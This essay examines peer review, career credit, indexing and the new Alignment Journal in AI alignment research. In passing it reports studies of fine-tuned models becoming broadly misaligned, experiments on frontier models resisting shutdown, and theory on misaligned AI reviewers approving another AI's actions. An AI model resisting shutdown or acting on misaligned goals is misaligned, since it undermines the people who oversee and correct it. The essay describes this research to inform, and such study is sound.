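These two cases show what referees changed in papers that *Nature* accepted. They don't show how often referees in general miss errors, and Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, describe even the basic question of whether peer review is useful as contentious. Simple arithmetic at least shows what an editor gains by adding referees. If each of *n* referees independently has a probability *p* of noticing a particular error, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

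Suppose each referee independently has a 30% chance of noticing a particular error. Two referees would then both miss it 49% of the time, and three would all miss it 34% of the time. The miss rate is probably higher for errors that need unusual expertise to spot, because referees with similar training tend to overlook the same things. A co-reviewer who discusses the paper with a colleague before they write a joint report also adds less than an independent referee would.

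Language models may catch some of what people miss. In *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, Wilder argues that they already judge the soundness of papers better than the average review does, because they are better at finding errors in proofs, mistakes in code and departures from standard practice, but wants proper evaluations before anyone relies on them for this. If a model independently caught 60% of the errors that both referees missed in the example above, the share that got through would fall from 49% to about 20%. An AI check would also be well suited to catching the kind of slip that the *Nature* referees overlooked, such as two conflicting descriptions of the same study in one long reply.

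An automated check would be less helpful in deciding whether a finding deserves belief. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that no small, stable set of detectable signals separates good science from bad. Habits such as preregistration are useful prompts for discussion, but a reviewer can't treat them as a checklist. For example, the emergent misalignment paper's submitted manuscript included preregistered questions, which an automated check could have counted in its favor. Noticing that the final version left them out would have taken a closer comparison.

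### What referees can't check

Even a careful referee with plenty of time would have trouble checking some AI safety claims, partly because repeating the experiments is expensive. In the second round of review, Referee 3 confirmed that the code for the emergent misalignment paper was available and ran. Many referees do less, but this check is still far from repeating the study. For one comparison of question formats alone, Betley and colleagues tested ten trained versions of GPT-4o and eight each of two other OpenAI models. OpenAI gave them computing credits for the project, which a volunteer referee would not normally have.

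But other researchers did repeat the work, because the preprint and its data were public. Several teams found emergent misalignment in other models while *Nature* was still reviewing the paper. These replications are stronger evidence that the effect is real than the journal's approval is.

Referees also can't inspect a closed model. OpenAI does not publish the internals of GPT-4o or the data it learned from, and Josep Curto, another of the experts who spoke to the Spanish centre, listed this among the study's limitations. This matters because some feature of OpenAI's training could have contributed to the effect. Betley and colleagues addressed this partly by training a base version of Qwen2.5-Coder, whose internals are public. That model also became misaligned.

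In that test, the base model answered every question with more code after being trained on code, so the researchers had to present their questions as part of a web application. One answer was a line of code that would make the message "join my cult" pop up on a user's screen. This could count as insecure code, which the model had learned to write, or as emergent misalignment. The researchers therefore warn readers to treat the exact rates with caution. A referee could judge whether the warning was adequate, but could not use the Qwen result to work out what had happened inside GPT-4o.

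The third obstacle is that outside researchers can lose access to a model, which becomes more likely with time. If OpenAI stopped letting people train GPT-4o, nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment behind the 20% figure. If researchers tried it on a newer model and got 2%, they couldn't tell whether the original figure was wrong or OpenAI had changed how it trains its models. Review can't prevent this, but editors can reduce the damage by asking authors to include at least one model that anyone can download and keep. Betley and colleagues did this with Qwen, and they also published their training data and put their code in a permanent archive. Someone could still check the Qwen results years from now, though the effect in that model was much weaker than the GPT-4o effect that made the paper famous.

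## Who needs journal articles for a career?

A journal article can help its author get a job, a promotion or a grant, even if the referees did not improve it. How much it helps depends on the field. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and political scientists build careers mainly on journal articles, and legal scholars on law review articles, though books also matter in several of these fields. Most computer science departments accept papers at selective conferences in place of journal articles, as the 1999 tenure memo urged. Departments in these fields could therefore give an alignment researcher different amounts of credit for the same work.

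The number of papers matters too. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) complains that computer science has become more driven by metrics, and that students and young professors write more papers that are only just good enough for a conference. He repeats the remark that "Deans can't read but they can count", and adds that computer scientists often count papers too. According to siddevic, in *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, new university hires in theory and machine learning usually have a long list of papers, not just a few very good ones. This puts a researcher who spends two years on a single proof about AI shutdown at a disadvantage.

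### Journals that count

Some universities give credit only for articles in journals covered by a particular index, a searchable database of publications. The best-known indexes, Scopus and Web of Science, vet each journal before including it. Cho and colleagues, who edited TMLR, recalled that universities in South America and Europe were among those with such rules. Several authors had asked them to get the journal indexed, so they applied to both databases in mid-2024.

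Scopus approved TMLR on 14 January 2025, and the Directory of Open Access Journals, a list of free-to-read journals, approved it a day later. By then TMLR had published more than 1,700 papers, some of which may have earned their authors no credit at work. Cho and colleagues hoped for a decision from Web of Science in the first half of 2025, but in September 2026 the journal's home page, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, still did not mention one. An author whose university requires Web of Science should check the current Web of Science list before submitting.

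Universities keep track of which journals Scopus accepts. *List of Newly Added Scopus Journals in 2025* (2026), from WIUT, a university in Tashkent, gives the month Scopus accepted each journal. Any new journal starts outside the indexes, so the Alignment journal will presumably be unindexed for a while.

Web of Science matters partly because of the impact factor, a journal's average number of citations per recent article. The annual reports that contain impact factors cover only journals in Web of Science's core collection (Library Learning Space, 2025). If a journal published 200 articles over two years and they received 1,000 citations the year after, its impact factor would be 5. But if ten popular articles received 800 of those citations, the other 190 averaged about one each, and a committee that credited every author with a 5 would greatly overestimate most of them. This problem is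 a large part of the case for the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which opposes judging research by the journal that published it.

The choice of index also affects which citations a committee sees. The computer science panel in the UK's 2014 research assessment wanted to use Google Scholar, which picks up citations in preprints, as well as Scopus. REF 2014's *Sub-panel 11* records that the organizers could not agree with Google on how to get the data in bulk. Alignment researchers cite each other heavily in preprints and web posts, so a count based on Scopus alone would probably understate their influence.

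### Judging a few papers instead

In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts describes hiring committees in Europe that ask each applicant to attach three papers and then read them. They use the full publication list only to check that the applicant has enough experience to carry out their plans. The German and Dutch research funders DFG and NWO also limit how many publications an applicant can present, and the European Research Council allows up to ten. Huiberts finds that committee members who start counting papers or looking up conferences in a ranking are quickly embarrassed into silence when someone reminds them that the institution has committed to DORA.

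Huiberts publishes about one paper a year and has had stable employment, which should encourage people who do slow theoretical work. Asking applicants for three papers is far from universal, though. Every committee Huiberts served on did this, but only one or two of the employers Huiberts applied to did.

Reading everyone's papers also takes a lot of time. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Los Angeles Review of Books, 2024), a member of a philosophy hiring committee describes about 200 applications. At three papers each, that makes 600 papers. If one person spent an hour on each paper, a committee of five would need 120 hours per member before interviewing anyone. Most committees will therefore want a quicker way to draw up a shortlist, and going by the name of the journal or conference is about the quickest. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked candidates for a single paper, and he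 was not sure that anyone always read even that.

The UK goes further than most countries in telling assessors to ignore the type of publication. Its Research Excellence Framework (REF) grades university research every few years, and the government uses the results to help decide how to distribute about £2 billion a year. REF 2029 (2026) published the final rules for the next round on 11 November, and they forbid panels to regard any format as better than another. NCCPE, a British centre for public engagement, takes the new approach to mean that assessors no longer judge a work's quality by where it appeared.

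More detailed guidance from REF 2029 (2025), in a version updated in January 2026, has several consequences for careers:

- **Quality counts for more than quantity.** A department submits 2.5 pieces of work per full-time researcher, published over eight years. A department of 40 would submit 100, and has to explain itself if more than five depend on the same person. Someone with 30 papers therefore usually adds no more than someone with five equally good ones.
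- **Old papers stay behind.** A university generally cannot submit work that came out before it employed the author. Books and other very long projects are an exception. A candidate's past articles may still help them get hired, but mainly as a sign of what they will write next.
- **Unusual formats are eligible.** The list includes software, datasets and policy analyses. Research only has to be an investigation that leads to new insights and is "effectively shared", so a careful post on the Alignment Forum could in principle qualify.

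Few departments are likely to take that last option. Submitted work accounts for 55% of a department's overall result, and a cautious head of department may prefer an article that referees have already approved. Habits also change slowly. In *REF Assessment Process*, Dix found that many myths about journal and conference papers persisted after the 2014 assessment. Some paperwork still depends on format. Journal articles and conference papers in a numbered series must meet open-access rules unless they have an exemption, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Contribution to Knowledge and understanding*.

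### When AI writes the papers

AI has made a long publication list even weaker evidence of ability. Fortnow expects AI to produce more papers, and doubts that committees can tell what each author contributed. The order of names has never shown this in theory papers, because theorists list authors alphabetically. Many papers now disclose how the authors used AI, but once committees judge people by those disclosures, authors will word them carefully or even misleadingly. Recommendation letters are not much better as evidence. Fortnow thinks computer scientists already write the most positive letters they can without lying, and that AI now seems to write many of them.

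In November 2026 Fortnow publicized a statement from a group of theoretical computer scientists about hiring. They urge departments to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, which the candidate chooses, plus any number of earlier ones. They also want departments to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example with a "chalk talk" at the board or longer interviews about the mathematics.

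The limit could make journals more attractive. A researcher might have time to write either nine short conference papers or three long journal articles. A committee that counts papers will prefer the nine, but one that can consider only three may prefer the longer, more carefully checked articles. The statement does not favour journals, though, and a strong preprint might do just as well.

The advice is also easier on people who started earlier. A candidate with 15 papers from before July 2026 and six from after it could have 18 considered, while one who began a PhD that autumn and wrote ten papers could have three considered. The earlier papers should matter less as they age, but for several years the two groups will compete for some of the same jobs.

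Testing understanding seems the more useful of the two proposals, because it can expose someone who submitted a proof they cannot follow. It can't show who found the proof, since a candidate can study an AI's argument until they understand it. It may also reward fluent speakers. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era*, raise the concern that the videos STOC now requires could disadvantage authors who are not native English speakers. A chalk talk for a hiring committee could do the same to candidates.

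Fortnow also suggests AI could read the applications, and would do so more thoroughly than professors, especially for candidates from less familiar universities. This would address the problem of the 600 papers, though he suspects departments would be uneasy about it.

### Three illustrations

There seems to be no survey of which publications helped interdisciplinary safety researchers get hired or promoted, and the accounts above come from theorists and philosophers. The three cases below are therefore invented, and their ratings are rough judgements, not any employer's rules.

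| Who is judging | Journal article | Conference paper | Web post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy department | High | Low, unless the job is technical | Low |
| Computer science department | Medium to high | High | Low |
| Law school | High | Low | Low |
| AI company | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Visa official | High | Medium, with an explanation | Low |

This is a good time for a philosopher of AI to look for a permanent post. Palmer (2026) reports in *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* that by mid-October more than a dozen US philosophy departments had advertised tenure-track jobs focused on AI. Joshua Thurow, who chairs a department in Texas, had never seen one area dominate departments' searches so much. He explained that administrators who turn down other posts are excited about AI.

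Applicants usually send a writing sample. A published article is a good choice because specialists have already reviewed the argument, which helps if nobody on the committee works on AI. The philosopher could post an early draft on LessWrong to find objections, as Goldstein did with *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, but should list the journal version on the CV. They also need to start early, because a paper submitted in the summer may still be under review when applications are due that autumn.

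A philosopher might not need a university job. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Florida, told Palmer that half of his friends in the field had already gone to big technology companies, often to do very similar work. Those employers can judge a philosopher by drafts and conversations, so a journal article matters less to them.

**A computer scientist works with a law professor.** Suppose they test whether a chatbot obeys consumer protection law. A paper at ICML would earn the computer scientist full credit in their department, but eight pages leave little room for the legal argument, and the law professor's colleagues may never have heard of ICML. A law review article would have room for the argument and count for the law professor, but it might earn the computer scientist less credit. They may not be able to publish in both, because the law review might refuse a paper already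 in ICML's proceedings.

The safest plan is probably to write two separate papers from the start, one on the experiment and one on the legal analysis. In the UK, one paper might be enough. Under the REF guidance, a university can submit the same work to both the computer science and law panels if it fits both subjects. Each panel grades it separately and counts it as a whole piece of work, however many authors it has. Submitting two overlapping papers to the same panel would gain little, because the panel would count the shared material only once.

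Working on AI may help the computer scientist who is still looking for a job. In *Fall Jobs Post 2026*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) advise theory candidates to discuss AI in both their research and teaching statements, since departments need people to teach their new AI degrees.

**An independent researcher applies to an AI company and needs a visa.** The company's researchers can read a web post, run the code and ask about it in an interview. Journal publication adds fairly little if the experiment is good, though a conference paper shows that the applicant can finish a project and satisfy reviewers. Small safety organizations may ask for even less at first. In February 2026, Principia was hiring in London for research on theory relevant to AI safety, a job that paid $40,000 to $50,000 for six months. It asked applicants for a CV and a brief statement, among other things.

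Principia offered to help foreign applicants through the visa process but could not sponsor them. A researcher in that position might have to apply independently, and scholarly articles count as evidence for some visas for people of unusual ability. The official deciding the case probably won't know the field but can easily recognize a journal article as scholarly. A conference paper may need a letter explaining that computer scientists publish their main work at conferences. A web post would be harder to defend, even if most alignment researchers had read it.

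A researcher who gets a job because of a post may therefore still need a journal article for the visa. If the work involves machine learning, TMLR is a practical choice because it usually decides within a few months. Someone who plans to apply for a visa next year could post the results now, submit them to TMLR, and still have time to try another journal if TMLR rejects them.

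## Can a journal devoted to alignment work?

The Alignment Journal opened to submissions from anyone on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*). The managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, had announced the project early that year and later invited selected authors to submit. On the day it opened, the journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total, and the editors had found three of them.

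The journal therefore has no results to judge yet, but some of the same people had already tried parts of its design on two sets of conference proceedings.

### Earlier attempts

*The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, pointed out that authors who publish only on arXiv or the Forum can find it very hard to get deep feedback. One reader doubted that peer review would provide it, because in their experience of physics journals, the only useful referee comment had been about a typo in an equation and the rest was gatekeeping. No journal seems to have come of the proposal. The most likely reason is the amount of work involved, since the Forum already gave authors quick comments without anyone having to chase referees.

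ILIAD, an organization that supports mathematical research on alignment, heard several warnings about that workload and decided to start with conference proceedings. According to Proceedings of ILIAD (2025), about 120 people attended its first conference in 2024, and the organizers published nine papers from it. This took more than eight months, which they called "silly". They assigned each author two other submissions at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Someone in decision theory isn't qualified to check a proof about neural networks just because they know the alignment literature, as most of these reviewers presumably did.

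For the second issue, tied to the ODYSSEY conference of August 2025, the organizers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They also offered one reviewer of each accepted paper $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", a public summary and assessment that appears beside the authors' abstract. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at $300 each, plus the reviewer abstract, the cost came to about $850 a paper.

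The instructions for reviewer abstracts suggested 150 to 500 words and asked for specific faults instead of an overall verdict. In one of the papers, Aryeh Brill modelled how an AI system divides a fixed capacity between circuits for single tasks and circuits that help with every task. Brill's own abstract reports that general capabilities emerge abruptly at a certain scale. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, called this the most important observation but warned that nothing in the model learns, and that the paper doesn't explain why so many general circuits appear at once. These limitations matter when judging whether the result applies to real language models.

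Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues described the trial in *An Alignment Journal* in April 2026. The organizers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the reviewer abstracts, but there was very little conflict. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors after the conference. The offer of payment may have helped get the first reports in on time, but so may the conference deadline. The organizers had not yet sent the payments or asked reviewers what they thought of them, so the trial is better evidence for reviewer abstracts than for payment.

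### Claims that outlast a model

Unlike the proceedings, the Alignment Journal does not let authors publish the same work elsewhere, so an author who sends it a good paper gives up the chance to publish that paper at ICML. In return, the journal offers referees for work that conferences often handle badly.

In its statement of scope, the Alignment Journal asks for claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem, a protocol with an analysed guarantee, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". It welcomes experiments if they test such a claim. By choosing work that should age slowly, the editors partly avoid the problem of research going out of date during review.

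A paper then has to pass three tests:

- **Correctness.** Readers should be able to believe the claims, and serious caveats belong somewhere prominent, such as the abstract.
- **Insight.** The paper must improve people's understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score usually isn't enough, but a good synthesis of known results can be.
- **Value.** There must be some alignment researchers for whom no other paper is more worth reading at the moment.

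The last test is much harder to pass than TMLR's, which requires only that some readers would be interested. Passing it also depends on what else is available, so a sound proof could fail because a clearer paper on the same question came out a month earlier.

Editors reject several kinds of paper without review, including benchmarks, datasets, and tests of model capabilities or tendencies that offer no conceptual advance. They also reject interpretability papers that report what researchers found inside a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

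Thornley's theorems about shutdown would easily fit this scope. The TMLR experiment on shutdown resistance is a less clear fit. It measures a tendency of particular models, which seems like grounds for rejection, but the editors also list "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems" among the work they especially want. The researchers would probably have to argue that the experiment teaches something that will still matter after people stop using those thirteen models.

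One objection to the Alignment Journal's focus on foundational research is that it is too narrow, since much of what people know about the safety of current models comes from experiments the journal would reject. In its first announcement, the journal defended the focus by saying that conferences serve foundational research poorly, and left the editorial board free to widen the scope later. That is a reasonable place to start, because experimenters can already submit to TMLR, ARR or the big conferences, while specialists in agent foundations have few good options. But the journal's name could mislead outsiders. A government official who read only the Alignment Journal would miss most of the evidence about how current models misbehave.

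The scope is broader than usual in that the editors want more negative results, including refutations of published work and failed attempts to formalize an idea, if the author can state why the attempt failed. A researcher who spends a year on an approach that doesn't work could save others from repeating it by writing it up, but few journals would publish the paper.

### The first four papers

*Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, a paper under review, is an example of the work the editors have in mind. It is about whether a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions when none of the reviewers shares the user's values.

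Suppose the user cares equally about profit and safety, while one AI reviewer cares only about profit and the other only about safety. If both have to approve, an action can go ahead only if it improves both, so the user gains. If the rule allows one disapproval, an action that adds 3 to profit and takes 10 from safety would go ahead, and the user would lose 7. With two reviewers of each kind, both safety reviewers would disapprove, exceeding the limit of one, so the panel would block the action.

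The general condition covers a rule that tolerates *k* disapprovals. After removing any *k* reviewers, the user's interests must still equal a weighted sum of the remaining reviewers' interests, with no negative weights. The sum may include an extra term as long as no available action makes that term negative. The theorem doesn't depend on which models are on the panel, so it passes the deletion test. Its referee must also be able to check the mathematics and know why anyone would want to use misaligned reviewers. The editors had found neither of the two referees they wanted.

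Two other papers are also theoretical. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* examines when an AI that passes an idealized form of alignment training would still cause a catastrophe by optimizing too hard. *General Agents Contain World Models* extends an earlier theorem, which showed that if an agent is capable enough across many goals, someone can roughly reconstruct its environment by querying it. The new version also covers agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment.

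The fourth, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, describes the limitations of 23 approaches to controlling a superintelligent AI. It had found two of its three reviewers, more than any other paper, perhaps because more people feel able to judge a survey than a theorem.

Surveys like this one would have trouble meeting the journal's rule that every submission must already be a public preprint, because arXiv's computer science section doesn't accept surveys until they have passed peer review. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't accept, so the journal could be useful to survey authors who offer the "deep synthesis" it requires.

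### Is there room for speculative philosophy?

When the founders first described the project, a LessWrong reader asked whether they would consider very speculative philosophy, arguing that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical. Riedel replied that the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor in that field, and that a new technical journal takes a risk by publishing work judged by less objective standards, because "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us". Riedel suggested that separate mathematical, empirical and philosophical sections might help, but would be hard to get right so early. But Riedel saw no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that matters.

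The editors later adopted a scope that includes decision theory and moral philosophy, and one senior editor, Seth Lazar, is a philosopher. For now, the editors are unlikely to review papers on the ethics or governance of AI, and they reject position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

A philosopher with a precise argument therefore has a chance of publishing in the journal, but someone still looking for the right concepts will have to keep posting on the Forum. This seems sensible, because a referee can't do much with an argument whose terms keep changing. But the journal will miss some of the field's most original thinking, at least until somebody makes it precise.

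### Paying reviewers

The shortage of referees is the biggest practical threat to the journal. The founders address this partly by letting people volunteer. The home page shows every paper under review with a button for volunteering to referee it, and the editor decides whether the volunteer is qualified. Editors also take suggestions from authors, but usually invite at most one person from each author's suggestions.

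The other part of the answer is money. In April, Riedel and colleagues expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and gave this formula as a possible starting point:

payment = *q* × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for the reviewer abstract

Here *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one, and "early" means before a four-week deadline. For a 20-page paper, the formula gives:

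| Review | Base | Extra for quality | Extra for speed | Reviewer abstract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in three weeks | $500 | $0 | $100 | $0 | $600 |
| Excellent, in two weeks, with the abstract | $500 | $500 | $200 | $300 | $1,500 |

The balance between speed and quality looks about right for papers of this length. A reviewer who takes two more weeks to turn an ordinary review into an excellent one gives up $200 and gains $500. For a five-page paper, the gain is also $200, so the reviewer has no financial reason to take the extra time.

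Proofs are a bigger problem because the page count leaves out appendices. If a 30-page manuscript has 15 pages of proofs in an appendix, the base payment is $400 instead of $700. The reviewer would earn nothing extra for checking those proofs, which conference reviewers tend not to do. The founders mention adjusting the page count for papers with long appendices, and they would probably have to do so often.

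If one reviewer of a 20-page paper earns $1,500 and two others earn $600 each, reviewing the paper costs $2,700, close to the $3,000 average the founders consider reasonable. They compare that average with the fees many open-access journals charge authors. But the journal also pays reviewers for papers it rejects. If it accepted half of the papers it reviewed, it would pay reviewers about $5,100 per published paper, assuming these rates and no reviewer abstracts for rejected papers.

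Payment can also backfire. The founders cite Israeli childcare centres where more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. A researcher who would review a paper as a favour to the field might turn down the same job at $600. Reviewers could also quarrel with editors over whose work was excellent, or suspect them of paying their friends more. The founders said they would change or drop the scheme if it had bad effects.

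A trial at a medical journal suggests that the benefits of paying reviewers may be modest. Of the reviewers invited with an offer of cash, 50% completed a review, compared with 42% of those invited without one. The median review time fell from 12 days to 11, and editors rated the reports about equally good. An increase of eight percentage points would still help a journal that had found only three of nine reviewers.

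Some of the reviewers the journal needs can't accept payment, including most government researchers and many foreign students in the United States. The founders plan to let reviewers donate their payment to charity, but admit that this is a much weaker incentive.

### What changed between April and October

The founders published their plans early so that people could object to them, and presented many of them as tentative. They have since settled several questions:

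| Feature | Plan in April 2026 | Position by 22 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance tests | Undecided | Correctness, insight and value |
| Preprints | Encouraged | Required, with a few exceptions |
| Paid review | An experiment, at roughly $500 to $2,000 per review | Adopted, with a bonus for early reports |
| Reviewer abstracts | One for every accepted paper | Adopted, now called "review summaries" |
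| Reviewers' names | Published by default if the paper is accepted | "Attributed" review is still one of the journal's main features |
| Extended conference papers | Under consideration | Allowed if they add something substantial |
| Appeals | Undecided | The full senior editorial board hears them |

The payment formula was only an example, and the home page doesn't give any rates.

Under the April plan, reviewers stay anonymous during the discussion, which is private. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes their names unless an editor grants an exception. If it rejects the paper, the authors may publish the discussion, but the reviewers remain anonymous. This credits reviewers of good papers, but the founders acknowledge that it does little about a reviewer who unfairly gets one rejected.

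The Alignment Journal also planned to let authors withdraw an accepted paper if they can't agree with the reviewers on the wording of the reviewer abstract. An editor who has already spent $2,700 on a paper will want to avoid a withdrawal, and might press the reviewers to soften a fair criticism. The ODYSSEY abstracts that the founders published are frank, but authors there had less at stake because they could also publish elsewhere.

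### Who might have a conflict of interest?

Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, by consensus for now. For most papers, they recruit an action editor to run the review. Seven advisers have no editorial duties, but those who agree to act as ombudsman can hear complaints against the editors.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year, with some support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind help from NTT Research, where Riedel works. A reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered money, hoping to make it more prestigious to publish tests of their models' capabilities. Riedel thought the risk of bias, or the appearance of it, would outweigh the benefit. He thought personal donations from current or former employees might be acceptable, and he hoped for a broad base of funders like arXiv's.

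The journal turns down company money, but one of its senior editors, Benjamin Van Roy, leads a team at Google DeepMind, and its advisers include Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Jacob Tsimerman of OpenAI. Any alignment journal would want these people, but sooner or later it will receive a paper from one of their colleagues or direct competitors. In April the founders had not settled a policy on conflicts of interest.

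A very strict conflict-of-interest policy wouldn't work in such a small field, because many of the qualified referees have worked with the authors or argued with them online. Publishing the reviewers' names also helps, since readers can then look for connections themselves, though not for rejected papers.

### AI in the review process

Under the Alignment Journal's plans, authors, reviewers and editors can use AI however they like, as long as they take responsibility for what they write. Reviewers must tick a box to disclose how they used it, and everyone in the discussion can see their answer. The founders expected alignment researchers to use these tools anyway, so they concentrated on three jobs the journal itself could do.

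They prioritized finding reviewers. Existing software often uses citations to identify related papers, so it can miss the connection between two groups that study the same problem in different words and never cite each other. A language model might identify an economist's work on contracts as relevant to a paper about AI incentives. A bad suggestion does little harm because the editor can ignore it.

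The second job is to check new submissions for mistakes that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. If the checks prove reliable, the system might return a flawed paper to its authors before an editor sees it. The authors could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any real problems.

The third is to give reviewers a report from a specialized AI service, at about $30 a paper. Reviewers would see the AI report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't steer them all towards the same points.

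The best evidence the founders cite comes from AAAI's 2026 conference, which gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review for less than $1 per paper. Survey participants rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, by the widest margin on spotting technical errors. The AI reviews were weakest on novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said an AI review had changed their evaluation. AI could therefore help a good deal with the journal's test of correctness but much less with its test of value.

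AI can also comment on the reviews. At ICLR in 2025, an AI system sent private suggestions to reviewers whose comments were vague or unprofessional, or raised points the paper had already answered. About 27% of them revised their reviews, and in blind comparisons, human judges preferred the revised version 89% of the time. ARR has weaker evidence for REVAS, because REVAS measured its own success. The founders want to try something similar to the ICLR system, with editors checking the suggestions first.

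Bad papers written by AI may be harder to deal with. Riedel expected that editors could reject them by hand at first, and pointed to *Quantum*, a ten-year-old physics journal that readily waives its fee and has not been overrun. ARR's experience in 2026 is less reassuring. The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers but not its editors, who would be the first to handle a surge in submissions.

### How fast could it be?

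Riedel's ambitious goal is to publish papers about a month after submission. The example payment scheme gives reviewers four weeks for their first reports alone, before any discussion or revision, so nearly everyone would have to finish early to meet that goal. Riedel didn't expect to reach this speed at the start. A more realistic aim for the first year would be to beat TMLR's median of 97 days for short papers, which would be much faster than the eight months the first ILIAD proceedings took.

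The founders have promised to publish their turnaround times, along with figures on reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction. They wrote in the first announcement that the project could fail, for example by wasting researchers' time or becoming a bottleneck for people chasing status. They said they would continue only if the community found it useful. If they close it, the accepted papers will stay online.
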